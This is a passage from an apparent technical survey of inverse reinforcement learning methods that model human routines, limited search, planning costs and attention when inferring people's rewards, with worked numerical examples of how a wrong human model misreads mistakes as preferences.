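The museum visitor might have an option called "bus and walk". She can start it only at the museum, its policy is to board the bus and then walk from the station, and α is 0 at the station and 1 at the hotel. A single action is also an option that always stops after one step, so a person can choose between routines and single actions in the same decision. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, argue that human habits work much like this, with a deliberate process choosing between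 single actions and habitual sequences.

Cundy and Filan use options to model the people whose rewards they want to infer. They describe someone who crosses a city by taxi or on foot because both have worked well for him before, and who never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle. They do not want an algorithm to conclude that he enjoys sitting in taxis.

The commuter may have the same habit. If he only ever compares the taxi with walking, he chooses just as he did in the week of the puncture, and five rides raise the probability of reward B (time and a liking for taxis) to only 55 per cent, not 99.4. Reaching 99.4 per cent would take about 120 rides. But the bicycle now works, so an observer who lists everything the commuter could do will include it.

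Even a suspicion that the commuter overlooks the bicycle makes a large difference to what the observer infers. Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a one in ten chance that the commuter never considers cycling. After five taxi rides, the observer puts that chance at about even, and the probability of B at 78 per cent. If the observer instead starts with even odds that the commuter never considers cycling, the probability of B ends at 60 per cent.

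Cundy and Filan's formal model is less extreme than their story. It always includes each individual action among the options, so the commuter could still cycle home by deciding at each turn. The prospect of mistakes puts him off, because the model uses self-consistent values, which allow for later errors. Suppose the ride has five junctions, and a wrong turn at any of them loses ten minutes. With β = 2 he goes wrong at each junction 12 per cent of the time, so he expects to lose six minutes in all. Cycling is now worth −1.6, slightly less than the taxi's −1.5, assuming he makes no mistakes in taking a taxi. Five taxi rides then raise the probability of B to 93 per cent. That probability falls towards 55 per cent as unfamiliar routes become longer and more confusing.

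### Inferring a reward when the options are hidden

An observer sees the museum visitor board the bus and walk from the station, but cannot tell whether she made one decision or two. Cundy and Filan's method, Bayesian Inverse Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning (BIHRL), allows for both possibilities. For each candidate reward, it works as follows.

1. Compute the value Q(s, o) of every option o in every state s. This is the reward expected while the option runs plus the value of the state in which it stops.
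2. Use the Boltzmann rule to turn these values into P(o | s), the probability of choosing option o in state s.
3. Find every sequence of options that could have produced the observed actions.
4. For each sequence, multiply the probabilities of its choices together, and multiply the result by the probability that those options would produce exactly the observed actions.
5. Add up the results for all the sequences, and multiply the total by the prior probability of the reward.

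In symbols, the likelihood from steps 3 to 5 is

P(actions | reward) = Σ P(actions | options) × Π P(o | s)

where the sum runs over the option sequences and the product over the choices within each one.

Suppose the visitor's β is 1 and "bus and walk" is her only routine. If she cares only about time, the tram is worth −0.5, the bus as a single action −2.27 and the routine −2. The routine is worth more than the bus alone because it commits her to walking, whereas if she chooses only the bus, she might then mistakenly wait for the shuttle. The table compares this time-only reward with one that adds 1 for the view from the bus.

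| Explanation of "bus, then walk" | Time only | Time and view |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate choices | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| One choice of the routine | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.46 |

One trip favours the hypothesis that the visitor likes the view by 1.8 to 1. For an observer who doesn't know about the routine, the two probabilities are 0.11 and 0.23, and the ratio is 2.2 to 1. The difference is modest because the visitor still considers the tram. Knowing someone's routines matters more when the routines keep them from considering a better alternative, as they did for the commuter.

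The example also shows a weakness in the model. If the visitor cares only about time, acquiring the routine raises her probability of boarding the bus from 15 to 28 per cent, although it does not let her do anything new. This happens because the routine adds an item to the Boltzmann sum, like the second taxi firm in the commuter's town. An observer who assumes people have many overlapping routines that lead to the same place will therefore expect them to go there often. That may describe habit fairly well, but the size of the effect depends on how the observer happens to list the routines.

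Cundy and Filan find the sequences in step 3 by working along the observed path. At each state they list all the option sequences that could have led there, then extend each one with every option that fits the next few actions. The list soon becomes very long. If every stretch of a path fits some option, a path of 20 actions can be divided in 2¹⁹ = 524,288 ways. Cundy and Filan conclude that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible option destinations, and regard this as a major obstacle to practical use.

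The observer can compute the likelihood without listing every sequence, because each choice in the model depends only on the current state. For each point on the path, the observer keeps one number, the total probability of all the sequences that end there. For the visitor who cares only about time, this number is 0.122 at the station. At the hotel it is 0.160 + 0.122 × 0.731 = 0.25, where 0.731 is her probability of choosing to walk from the station. A path of 20 actions has only 210 stretches to check.

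The number of possible routines, or options, is a harder problem. If an option prescribes one of six actions in each of 500 states, there are 6⁵⁰⁰, or about 10³⁸⁹, possible options, and a person may have any combination of them. When the options are unknown, Cundy and Filan search over rewards and sets of options together, using a version of PolicyWalk that proposes a neighbouring set of options along with each neighbouring reward. A reward's estimated probability is the fraction of steps the search spends at that reward, regardless of the options paired with it.

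### The taxi grid

Cundy and Filan tested the method on simulated taxi drivers, using a standard problem from research on hierarchical learning. A driver moves around a 5-by-5 grid, picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and delivers the passenger to another. The 500 states combine 25 taxi positions, 5 passenger positions (the four landmarks and the taxi) and 4 destinations. The reward is −1 for each move, −10 for a failed pick-up or drop-off, and 20 for a successful delivery.

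The observer knows all this except which cells, up to five of them, are free to enter, perhaps because they have little traffic or the driver enjoys them. Cundy and Filan count about 6.7 million candidate rewards, but they count the same set of cells again for each order in which it can be listed. Without the repeats there are 68,406.

In earlier work, the driver usually had routines for going straight to each landmark, which are parts of the best plan. Cundy and Filan instead gave their driver routines that end in cells near the landmarks. They compare this to a driver who finds a landmark by first going to his workplace, which is next to it. Such routines are useful but sometimes take the driver out of his way.

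The observer saw five trips by such a driver. BIHRL, whose model included his routines, kept assigning the true reward a high probability as the number of trips grew. Ordinary Bayesian IRL, which applied the Boltzmann rule to single actions, assigned it a lower and lower probability.

We would expect this pattern from a systematic error. Suppose a routine adds two moves to every trip, and the driver can choose only between this detour and the direct route. With β = 0.8, the Boltzmann rule gives the detour a probability of 17 per cent if every move earns −1, and 50 per cent if the two extra moves are free. Each trip therefore favours the reward with free cells by 3 to 1, and five trips favour it by more than 200 to 1.

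In a harder version of the test, the observer did not know the driver's routines. The prior allowed up to three routines, each leading to one of 16 cells near the landmarks, which makes 697 possible sets. After five trips by a driver with β = 0.8, BIHRL gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, while ordinary Bayesian IRL gave it less than 0.03.

The result shows that an observer can learn something about both a person's routines and their wants from the same behaviour, at least when the right routines are on a short list. It is much weaker evidence about real people, because the driver followed the model that BIHRL assumes and the observer knew his β. A real driver might have routines outside the list or choose among them in some other way.

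### Guessing the target in Wikispeedia

The only test on human behaviour used Wikispeedia, an online game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. Cundy and Filan modelled a player as getting a reward of −1 for each click and 20 for reaching the target. They added routines for navigating to the pages that players had visited most often, such as "United States", "Europe" and "United Kingdom". In their model, players made choices inside a routine with β = 3, and chose among routines and single links with a much lower β.

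Cundy and Filan fitted this lower β and the number of routines on half of the games. The best fit had β = 0.4 and about 150 routines. When two links differ in value by 1, a player with β = 3 picks the better one 95 per cent of the time, and a player with β = 0.4 only 60 per cent. They find it plausible that a typical player knows a hundred or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly, but hardly knows the rest.

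On the other half of the games, each model used a player's first few clicks to predict which of two pages was the target. The wrong option was a random page equally far from the page the player had reached. Guessing would be right half the time. The model without routines was right 62 per cent of the time on average, and the model with routines 66 per cent. This small gain brought the model level with an earlier method that compares the texts of the articles, but not with the best earlier method, which used hand-built features.

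The gain also does not prove that players plan in routines. Routines that lead to popular pages make the model expect more clicks towards them, but players may click on whatever looks familiar or well connected without planning beyond that click. A fair comparison would give the model without routines a preference for popular pages too. Cundy and Filan left out games in which the player used the back button, because an action that depends on earlier pages does not fit their MDP. Those games probably contained many of the players' clearest mistakes.

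Wikispeedia is also an easier test than the usual reward inference problem. Each player is assigned a target page, and the observer only has to identify it. The observer doesn't have to infer how much a player dislikes each click or whether the player enjoys reading some pages.

### Subgoals in the task and in the planner

The closest earlier work that Cundy and Filan cite is a 2016 subgoal model by Ryo Nakahashi, Chris Baker and Joshua Tenenbaum. It assumes that a person is pursuing a set of goals, some of which consist of subgoals, and uses Bayesian inference to infer which part of the observed behaviour serves which goal. The task itself imposes this hierarchy, just as anyone who wants to post a letter must first get a stamp, however well they plan. In Cundy and Filan's model, the planner creates the hierarchy by breaking up the task to make it easier, and may take a worse route as a result.

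Both models could explain why a woman passes a café on her way to the post office every week. The subgoal model can treat the café as somewhere she wants to go, and BIHRL can treat it as a landmark she uses to find her way. A helpful assistant should include the café in her route if she wants to visit it, but show her the shortcut if she only uses it as a landmark. Giving her a map might show which explanation is right, because she should stop going to the café if she needed it only for directions.

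Cundy and Filan prefer their own approach partly because a general reward function can describe more kinds of task and needs less domain knowledge. But the subgoal model is the better description when the stages are part of what the person wants, because a reward that depends only on the present state cannot always express this. For example, if a visit to the post office is worthwhile only after a visit to the stationer's, its reward depends on what the person has already done.

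*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers such rewards from behaviour. It represents a reward as a reward machine, a small diagram of stages in which the reward for a step depends on the stage the person has reached. The algorithm searches for the most probable machine given the demonstrations, and in the paper's tests it compares favourably with an earlier method that could learn only all-or-nothing rewards. However, it learns from an expert and puts the stages in the reward rather than in the person's planning. If the demonstrator is a poor navigator who always goes by way of the café, a machine that rewards "café, then post office" will fit her behaviour well.

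### Later work on options and subgoals

More recent methods use options for various purposes, and some never infer what a person wants. *SPLASH!* (2025) does learn a reward, for long tasks with an opponent. People demonstrate the task by choosing among ready-made routines. The algorithm first imitates these choices by fitting a policy to them, then uses ranked trajectories to train a reward that gives better-ranked ones higher scores. The designers define the routines in advance and record which one the demonstrator chose, so the algorithm doesn't face the problem of hidden options that BIHRL was built to solve. It handles poor demonstrations by ranking them, without trying to explain why a planner with those routines would go wrong.

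*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) starts from what people say they want. It uses one reward function for choosing among options and another for the actions inside each option, so the same action can earn a different reward depending on the subtask. For example, a person could ask a robot to clear the table before washing up and to move slowly when carrying glasses. The robot then learns a policy for each level by reinforcement learning. This avoids guessing what a person wants from clumsy behaviour, but it can capture only what the person thinks to mention.

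Psychological research could help with the remaining problem of working out which options a person has. Cundy and Filan suggest that good models of human behaviour might provide strong priors that narrow the possibilities. Correa and colleagues' findings suggest one such prior: people are more likely to have routines for reaching places that lie on many shortest routes. *Learning to Decompose* (2025) reports that neural networks trained to find their way through graphs develop subgoal preferences like those of people, which might offer another way to predict the routines. But Correa and colleagues told their participants where to go, and an observer who does not know the destination would have to infer it together with the routines. A prior based on shortest routes would also be less useful for predicting the routines of someone who learned her way around by following a friend.

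## Planners with limited search, foresight or attention

A person who plans without routines can still miss the best choice because she stops searching too soon, looks too few steps ahead, or overlooks something that matters. The Boltzmann rule does not represent these causes. Several other human models simulate a planner with limited time, foresight or attention, so the observer can attribute a poor choice to one of these limits.

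### Searching on a budget

Suppose a player in a maze game wants a blue gem that lies behind locked doors, and each key works only once. She picks up the nearest key and opens a door that brings her closer to the gem, but gets stuck because she needed to fetch two other keys first. An observer who assumes she plans well will conclude that she wanted something else. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) designed a human model that makes such failures unsurprising.

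1. She draws a search budget at random, which is the number of states she will examine before she acts.
2. She searches from where she is, mostly extending the paths that look shortest, until she finds the goal or uses up the budget.
3. She follows the path to the last state she examined.
4. When the path ends, or something unexpected happens, she draws a new budget and searches again.

The search budget comes from a negative binomial distribution. In the main experiments, the person continued after each state with probability 0.95 and stopped searching the second time she failed to continue, so her budget averaged 38 states. With a probability of 0.8, it would average 8.

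During the search, she examines state s next with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/τ), where f(s) is the number of steps to s plus her guess at the number still to go, and τ sets how random the search is. With τ = 0.1, a state whose total is one step shorter is about 22,000 times as likely to come next; with τ = 0.5, it is 7.4 times as likely. This is the Boltzmann rule applied to the states she considers instead of the actions she takes. Her guess can also mislead her in the same way every time. In the maze game, the guess was the distance to the gem ignoring the walls, which draws her towards the gem even when she should walk away from it to get a key.

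The observer sees the player's moves but not her goal or plans, and there are far too many possible plans to sum over them all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a particle filter, which keeps a limited number of guesses, called particles, each with a goal and a partial plan. A particle keeps its weight if its plan matches the player's next move and loses most of it otherwise. Suppose the observer has ten particles for each of three gems, and the player walks past the door to the red gem. If the plans in nine of the red particles, four of the yellow and two of the blue included opening that door, then 1, 6 and 8 particles keep their weight. Ignoring the little weight left on the others, the probabilities of the three goals are now about 7, 40 and 53 per cent.

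This method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), extends a particle's plan only when the person reaches the end of it. Ordinary Bayesian IRL must plan for every candidate goal in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the two on four tasks: a small taxi grid, the maze game, spelling words with stacked blocks, and attacks on a computer network. They also ran a version of Bayesian IRL that concentrated its planning on the states in the observed trajectories, which a real observer could not know in advance. The table gives each method's average computing time per step and the share of trajectories for which it ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the trajectory.

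| Task | Goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Maze game | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block words | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Network attacks | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

In the maze game and the network task, ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing, because its planning had not converged. Those results show how much computation SIPS saves, but they are little evidence of which human model is more accurate. With advance knowledge, Bayesian IRL ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in every task at this stage, although SIPS was ahead in three of the four after a quarter of the trajectory. The test also favoured SIPS, because its own human model had generated the suboptimal trajectories.

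SIPS was more confident in the right answer, giving the true goal an average probability of 0.87 in the network task, compared with 0.53 for Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge. Part of this gap probably comes from the settings for Bayesian IRL, in which reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, the discount factor was 0.9 and β was 1. If the player collects that reward once and the gem is five steps away, a step towards it is worth 0.66 and a step back 0.53. The Boltzmann rule then makes the right step only 1.13 times as likely as the wrong one, so the observer learns little from each move.

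The evidence from people favours SIPS but is limited. Eight people watched ten trajectories in the maze game, six of them with detours or failures, and judged the player's goal every six steps. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge. The two methods differed most clearly when the player turned back. Under the Boltzmann rule with a low β, undoing a step is a likely slip, so Bayesian IRL continued to favour the gem the player had been heading for. SIPS treated the turn as a sign of a new plan, as the human judges did. This comparison tests how people interpret others' behaviour, which may differ from how they plan. Separately, five people played the maze and block tasks themselves, and SIPS ranked their true goals first 79 per cent of the time in the maze tasks and 73 per cent in the block tasks.

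### Mazes that no reward explains

In SIPS, the observer must assume how large the person's budgets tend to be. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) infers this from behaviour as well, because people differ in how far they search.

Two mazes, each with an orange star and a blue one, illustrate why reward inference needs to model limited planning. In the first, a person walks to the orange star when she could have had the blue one, so she seems to prefer orange. In the second, the shortest route to each star is the same length as before, but the route to the orange star is harder to find, and she goes to the blue star. If the stars have different rewards, no choice of rewards makes both of her paths optimal.

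The Boltzmann rule cannot explain the change either, since it gives the orange star the same probability in both mazes. If she reaches the orange star nine times in ten in the easy maze and once in ten in the hard one, fitting the rule to equal numbers of trips through each maze makes her appear indifferent between the stars. An observer who allows for limited search can infer that she prefers orange but cannot always find the way. Jacob and colleagues suggest that an assistant could then help her with a hint at the start.

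In their model, the person draws a budget b and chooses an action after b steps of computation:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b) × P(a | s, reward, b)

The observer looks for the reward and the budget probabilities P(b) that together make the observed actions most likely. Running a separate simulation for every budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use anytime algorithms, which can return an answer whenever they are stopped. A search to twenty steps ahead includes the searches to one, two and three steps, so the observer can run it once and record what the person would have done at each depth.

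They first tested the method on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves, compared with 20 per cent for the Boltzmann model. A random choice among four directions would be right 25 per cent of the time, so either the Boltzmann model fitted very badly or the scoring was stricter than the description suggests.

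Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors entirely to errors in the inferred rewards. Some of these prediction errors must arise because the agents chose their moves partly at random. But if their explanation is even partly right, the observer got the rewards wrong despite using the same model that produced the behaviour. The maze results include no direct measure of how accurate the inferred rewards were.

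The second test used recordings of 948 games between people. A speaker sees three colours and describes one of them, and a listener has to pick it out. If two of the colours are purple, calling one of them "blue" might make it easier to identify. To choose that word, the speaker has to imagine how a listener would understand each word. The budget is the number of rounds of this reasoning. From the speaker's words, the model identified the target 84.0 per cent of the time when it fitted a separate budget for each level of skill, and 82.7 per cent when it fitted one for each level of difficulty. A Boltzmann model was right 83.9 and 83.5 per cent of the time in the same two cases, and a listener who took every word literally was right 83.3 per cent of the time. Allowing for budgets therefore made almost no difference to accuracy, though the fitted budgets were plausible. The weakest players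 appeared to use words literally, and the stronger ones sometimes reasoned about the listener.

For chess, the budget was the number of positions examined in a tree search. The best budget model predicted 44.2 per cent of players' moves. A rival model that fitted how closely the search followed typical human moves reached 43.8 per cent, and plain imitation reached 42.1 per cent. The budgets again made sense, rising with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. But chess does not test reward inference, because everyone is trying to win. Jacob and colleagues also trained the function that evaluates positions on about six million moves before fitting the budgets.

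### The price of looking ahead

An observer has to guess a chess player's thinking from the moves. Felso (2024), in *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs*, used a game in which people plan with mouse clicks, so their planning can be observed. The player leads a spider out of a web through three rings of junctions, and each junction hides a gain or loss of money. Before moving the spider, the player can click on any junction to reveal its amount, for $1 a click.

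The amounts are ±$2 or ±$4 in the inner ring, ±$4 or ±$8 in the middle ring, and ±$24 or ±$48 in the outer ring, all equally likely. Before she clicks, a person expects every path to pay zero on average. If her first click reveals a gain, she can take that path, and if it reveals a loss, she can avoid it. A first click on the outer ring therefore improves her expected result by (24 + 48)/4 = $18, compared with $3 for the middle ring and $1.50 for the inner one. She should click on the outer ring first, but some people click near the start instead, and others do not click at all.

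Felso's explanation is that thinking has hidden costs. The model treats clicking as a separate decision problem. The states are the player's beliefs about the web, and the actions are to click again or stop planning. The model includes five possible costs: one for every click, one that grows with the depth of the junction, one for moving the mouse, one for departing from a forward order of search, and one for departing from a backward order. The player chooses her clicks by the Boltzmann rule, based on how much each is likely to improve her path after subtracting these costs. The observer knows the reward, which is money, and uses Bayesian IRL to infer the weights on the five costs.

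Suppose a player dislikes looking ahead as much as losing $6 for each ring. A click on the outer ring then costs her $1 + $18 = $19, more than the $18 it is worth, so she sensibly does not plan at all. But the cost per ring alone cannot make the inner ring her best first click. Clicking there is worthwhile only if the cost per ring is below 50 cents, and the outer ring is then better by at least $15.50. A $20 penalty for looking at a junction before the one that leads to it would explain why a player clicks on the inner ring first. A large enough cost for moving the mouse could explain it too, so even when we can see someone's planning, we may not be able to tell which cost is responsible.

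Felso reports that the extended model explained people's clicks better than simpler models. In an experiment that changed the costs of planning, the method reliably recovered individual differences in the depth cost for about 70 per cent of people. The inferred costs did not predict people's scores on questionnaires, including questions about their own planning. People may be poor judges of how much they plan, or the cost of clicking in a short game may have little to do with planning a career or a budget.

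### Foresight that changes with the situation

A driver may plan further ahead on an empty road than in heavy traffic. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, set out to infer both a reward and a planning depth that varies with the situation. They modified adversarial IRL, which trains a policy that imitates the participants against a discriminator that is trained to tell the policy's actions from theirs. The reward is the part of the discriminator that scores each action in each state.

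Kim and colleagues train several policies at once on the same reward. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything later. A short-sighted policy therefore still takes the distant future into account, though only roughly, whereas some earlier models of myopic people ignore it. After this training, another network, called a router, weights the policies according to the current state.

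Kim and colleagues applied the method to recordings of two games. In one, 52 people crossed a road on foot, and the policies looked 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway, and the policies looked between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds ahead. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched what people did in episodes held out of training.

| Model | Road crossing | Highway |
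|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths, varying with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

On the road crossing, most of the improvement over the standard method came from cutting off the explicit sum of rewards at one fixed depth. On the highway, about half the improvement came from letting the depth vary with the state instead of fixing it for the episode. But direct imitation predicted people better than any model that learned a reward, and on the highway a simple rule based on the time to a collision did as well as imitation.

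The new method made better predictions, but its rewards differed from the standard method's only slightly more than they differed between two of its own training runs. On average, the correlation between the two methods' rewards was about 0.75 for the road crossing and 0.86 for the highway, compared with about 0.80 and 0.87 between two runs of the new method. Kim and colleagues count this consistency in the method's favour, but it means that the better predictions are no evidence of a more accurate reward. This is unsurprising because the router, which lets depth vary with the state, is trained only after the reward and the policies are final, so it can improve the predictions without changing the reward.

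It is also unclear how well the inferred depth measures foresight. Kim and colleagues looked at how much the inferred depth shifted when a vehicle was near. More impulsive people had a larger shift on the highway (a correlation of 0.42 after allowing for their scores in the game) but a smaller one at the road crossing (−0.25, which could be chance). Kim and colleagues reconcile the two results by noting that the typical shift was towards deeper policies on the highway and shallower ones at the crossing. However, estimates of the highway shift from separate training runs agreed poorly, with a reliability of 0.17 to 0.28.

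Limiting foresight can be useful even if it reveals nothing about rewards. Kim and colleagues cite the Google Maps project, in which a planner that looked ten steps ahead predicted drivers' routes at least as well as one with no limit.

### Overlooking the ice

A driver with plenty of time and foresight may still skid on a patch of ice that she did not notice. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who forms a simplified picture of the road, called a construal, and then plans perfectly within it. A construal C is the set of objects she takes into account, and its value is

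value(C) = expected reward from planning with C − number of objects in C

She chooses a construal with probability proportional to exp(value(C) + bias(C)). The bias adds a weight λ for each object of a given kind in the construal, so someone who has rarely driven in winter might have a negative λ for ice. The observer adds up the probabilities of all the construals that could have led to her route and looks for the weights that make that route most likely.

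Banerjee and colleagues built a small driving game in which the car slips sideways on ice with probability 0.4. Reaching the goal earns 100, hitting a traffic cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. Driving over a patch of ice between two cones loses 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average. Noticing the ice is therefore worth 4 − 1 = 3, where the 1 is for the attention it takes and the small loss from a detour is ignored. An unbiased driver notices this patch 95 per cent of the time. A bias of λ = −10 against noticing ice lowers the value to −7, and the driver almost never notices it. If the ice lies between two parked cars, a slip would turn a gain of 100 into a loss of 100, so noticing it is worth about 0.4 × 200 − 1 = 79, and she will still notice it unless her bias is much stronger.

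In simulations of 1,000 drivers, Banerjee and colleagues recovered the drivers' biases about ice and cones well, but not their bias about parked cars. When overlooking an object would be disastrous, a driver attends to it whatever her bias, so her behaviour reveals little about that bias.

They also tested whether ordinary IRL could account for an inattentive driver by assuming that she likes ice. They simulated 100 trips by a driver with λ = −10 for ice, and gave the IRL observer the true reward plus an unknown bonus for driving on ice, with a separate bonus for ice between cones. The observer could also adjust β, the discount factor and the rate of random actions. The best fit was still poor. The simulated driver crossed two patches between cones about equally often, while the fitted one crossed the first and mostly avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A bonus makes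 ice attractive wherever it lies, but the driver was neither seeking ice nor avoiding it. An assistant that relied on the inferred bonus would steer her onto ice instead of warning her about it.

The method also works on a larger scale, at least in simulation. Banerjee and colleagues took ten recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and added to each a simulated driver who attended to one other vehicle at a time. From 80 trips, or about 12 minutes of driving, they could recover three biases in which vehicles the driver watched. In all these experiments, the observer knew the driver's main reward, no human drivers took part, and the drivers never changed their construal during a trip. A real observer would have to infer what the driver wants and what she notices at the same time, and a real driver might notice something new partway through a trip.

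### Thinking only when it is worthwhile

Felso's costs and Banerjee and colleagues' construals both rest on resource rationality, the principle that people should think further only if doing so is likely to improve the decision enough to justify the effort. Correa and colleagues' rule for subgoals, which counts planning time along with walking time, follows the same principle. SIPS and the latent budget models do not require it, since their planners stop when the budget runs out, whether or not more searching would have helped.

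Resource rationality offers an explanation for people's mistakes, which helps to predict what they will do in a new situation. If someone overlooks ice because noticing it rarely matters, she should start noticing it once it does. But deciding what to think about can itself be hard, as it was for Matejka and McKay's decision-maker. Banerjee and colleagues' driver cannot work out the value of ignoring a patch of ice without knowing what would happen if she drove over it, so some part of her must already have taken the ice into account. Felso reduces the difficulty by assuming that a player judges each click as if it were her last before setting off. This is easier to compute, but it undervalues clicks that are useful only in combination.

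*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) provides a general framework for such models. It divides everything that shapes a person's behaviour into what the investigator fixes and what the investigator infers. Ordinary IRL fixes the planning as perfect and infers the reward. To understand a doctor's decisions, an investigator might instead fix the reward at what good medicine requires and infer how and how far the doctor departs from it.

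Their main example, inverse bounded rational control, describes a person who maximises

expected reward − a × effort of choosing − b × distortion of beliefs − c × surprise

The first penalty, for the effort of choosing, is Ortega and Braun's penalty for departing from habitual actions. The second is for acting on a model of the world that differs from what the evidence supports, and the third is for large changes in belief about the world's present state. Each penalty is a relative entropy, and their weights are a, b and c. The investigator can fit these weights to describe the person as more or less flexible, optimistic or ready to change her mind.

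The museum visitor is at the station, and the evidence makes it equally likely that the shuttle will take 10 minutes, worth −1 to her, or 30 minutes, worth −3. Under the belief penalty with b = 1, she weights these odds by the exponential of the values, so she acts as if the quick trip had a probability of 0.88. After the penalty for this distortion, the shuttle is worth −1.57 to her instead of −2. With a = 1, no surprise penalty and no prior habit, she waits for the shuttle 36 per cent of the time instead of 27, although her preferences have not changed. A negative b would make her a pessimist, and at b = −1 she would expect the slow trip with a probability of 0.88.

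Jarrett and colleagues offer the fitted weights as an "as-if" description that an investigator can use to compare doctors. They do not claim that a doctor's brain computes these quantities. That is reasonable for describing behaviour, but an assistant that acts on the inferred reward still has to work out whether a person takes the shuttle because they like it or because they are mistaken about it.

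### When a cost can explain anything

If the modeller can freely choose how unpleasant thinking is for a person, the model can fit any behaviour. Suppose the commuter takes a taxi every day, although cycling would save him five minutes. If remembering the bicycle and planning the ride is as unpleasant to him as six minutes of travel, his choice makes sense even if he cares only about time. If it is only as unpleasant as three minutes, he must also like taxis enough to make up the other two. The observer can infer from his rides only that the unpleasantness of thinking and his liking for taxis are together worth at least five minutes to him.

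The problem is worse if each alternative has its own cost. Take any reward, and any policy that gives every action some chance. Set the cost of considering action a in state s to

cost(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (1/β) log P(a | s) + a constant

where the constant only keeps the costs positive. A person who follows the Boltzmann rule after subtracting these costs will behave exactly as observed. The reward could have been anything, so the behaviour is no evidence about it. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that an observer who assumes nothing about the person can infer nothing useful, a limit that has its own mathematical literature.

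Modellers can guard against this by keeping the costs simple and using the same ones everywhere. Simple costs can still be wrong, but they lead to predictions that data could disprove. In Banerjee and colleagues' game, every object costs 1 to represent, whether it is a cone or a car, so only the bias weights can be adjusted. Felso compared models with every combination of the five costs to see which of them the data supported.

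A stronger check is to change how hard the thinking is while keeping the reward the same, as Jacob and colleagues' two mazes do. If the commuter's office puts a row of bicycles beside the taxi rank, remembering them takes no effort, and a man who only wanted to save time should start to cycle. Kim and colleagues propose a similar experiment for foresight, in which the same participants would play under different amounts of time pressure. The chess data already allow a rough version of this comparison, and the inferred budgets were larger in games that gave players more time. But players choose which kind of game to enter, so some of that difference may be due to who was playing.

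## What is inferred when the human model is wrong

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, give the example of a graduate student who loses sleep to meet a deadline and misses it anyway. The student underestimated how long the paper would take, and an observer who knows that people often do this can allow for it when inferring what the student wanted. A model of noisy rationality does not allow for it, because it treats errors as random, with no tendency towards underestimating. An observer using that model cannot rule out that the student overestimated the time needed and wanted to finish even later.

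### How a mistake becomes a preference

Suppose the commuter cares only about time (reward A) but forgets the traffic and believes the taxi takes 8 minutes, when it takes 15. He chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 2, using the times he believes, so he takes the taxi on 59 per cent of days and cycles on 40 per cent. The observer knows β and the real times, and assumes the commuter knows the times too. The observer therefore expects him to take the taxi on 27 per cent of days under reward A and on 73 per cent under reward B, which adds a liking for taxis.

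The real figure is closer to the prediction under B. Each taxi ride multiplies the odds of B by 2.74 and every other day divides them by 2.70, so the odds typically grow by about 22 per cent a day. Starting from even odds, the observer typically gives B a probability of 73 per cent after five days, 98 per cent after twenty and over 99.99 per cent after fifty. In general,

log(odds of B against A) ≈ n × (D_A − D_B)

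where n is the number of days. D_A and D_B are the relative entropies between the commuter's real choice frequencies and those the observer predicts under each reward, here 0.24 and 0.04. More data increases n but does nothing to the two distances. The observer becomes ever surer of whichever reward makes his wrong human model fit best.

If the observer can choose any strength for the liking, he will choose 0.7, which is equivalent to the seven minutes that the commuter gets wrong. His predictions then match the commuter's behaviour perfectly, so he cannot discover the error by watching more evenings. An assistant that acts on this reward will order a taxi every day, because the reward is −0.8 for the taxi and −1 for the bicycle. The commuter's average trip then rises from 13.1 minutes to 15.

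A systematic error also misled ordinary Bayesian IRL in the taxi grid, but in the case of the driver who overlooked ice, the observer could at least have noticed from the poor fit that something was wrong.

### Giving in to a doughnut

Some systematic errors come from temptation. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modelled people who choose where to eat on a small grid of streets. These people may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open, and they may discount hyperbolically, which means dividing a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and steps of a day, such a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but when day 30 comes she takes the $100.

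One simulated walker, Alice, sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café, then turns into a doughnut shop on the way. An identical doughnut shop was closer to where she started, so her path is a poor one whether she prefers doughnuts or the café.

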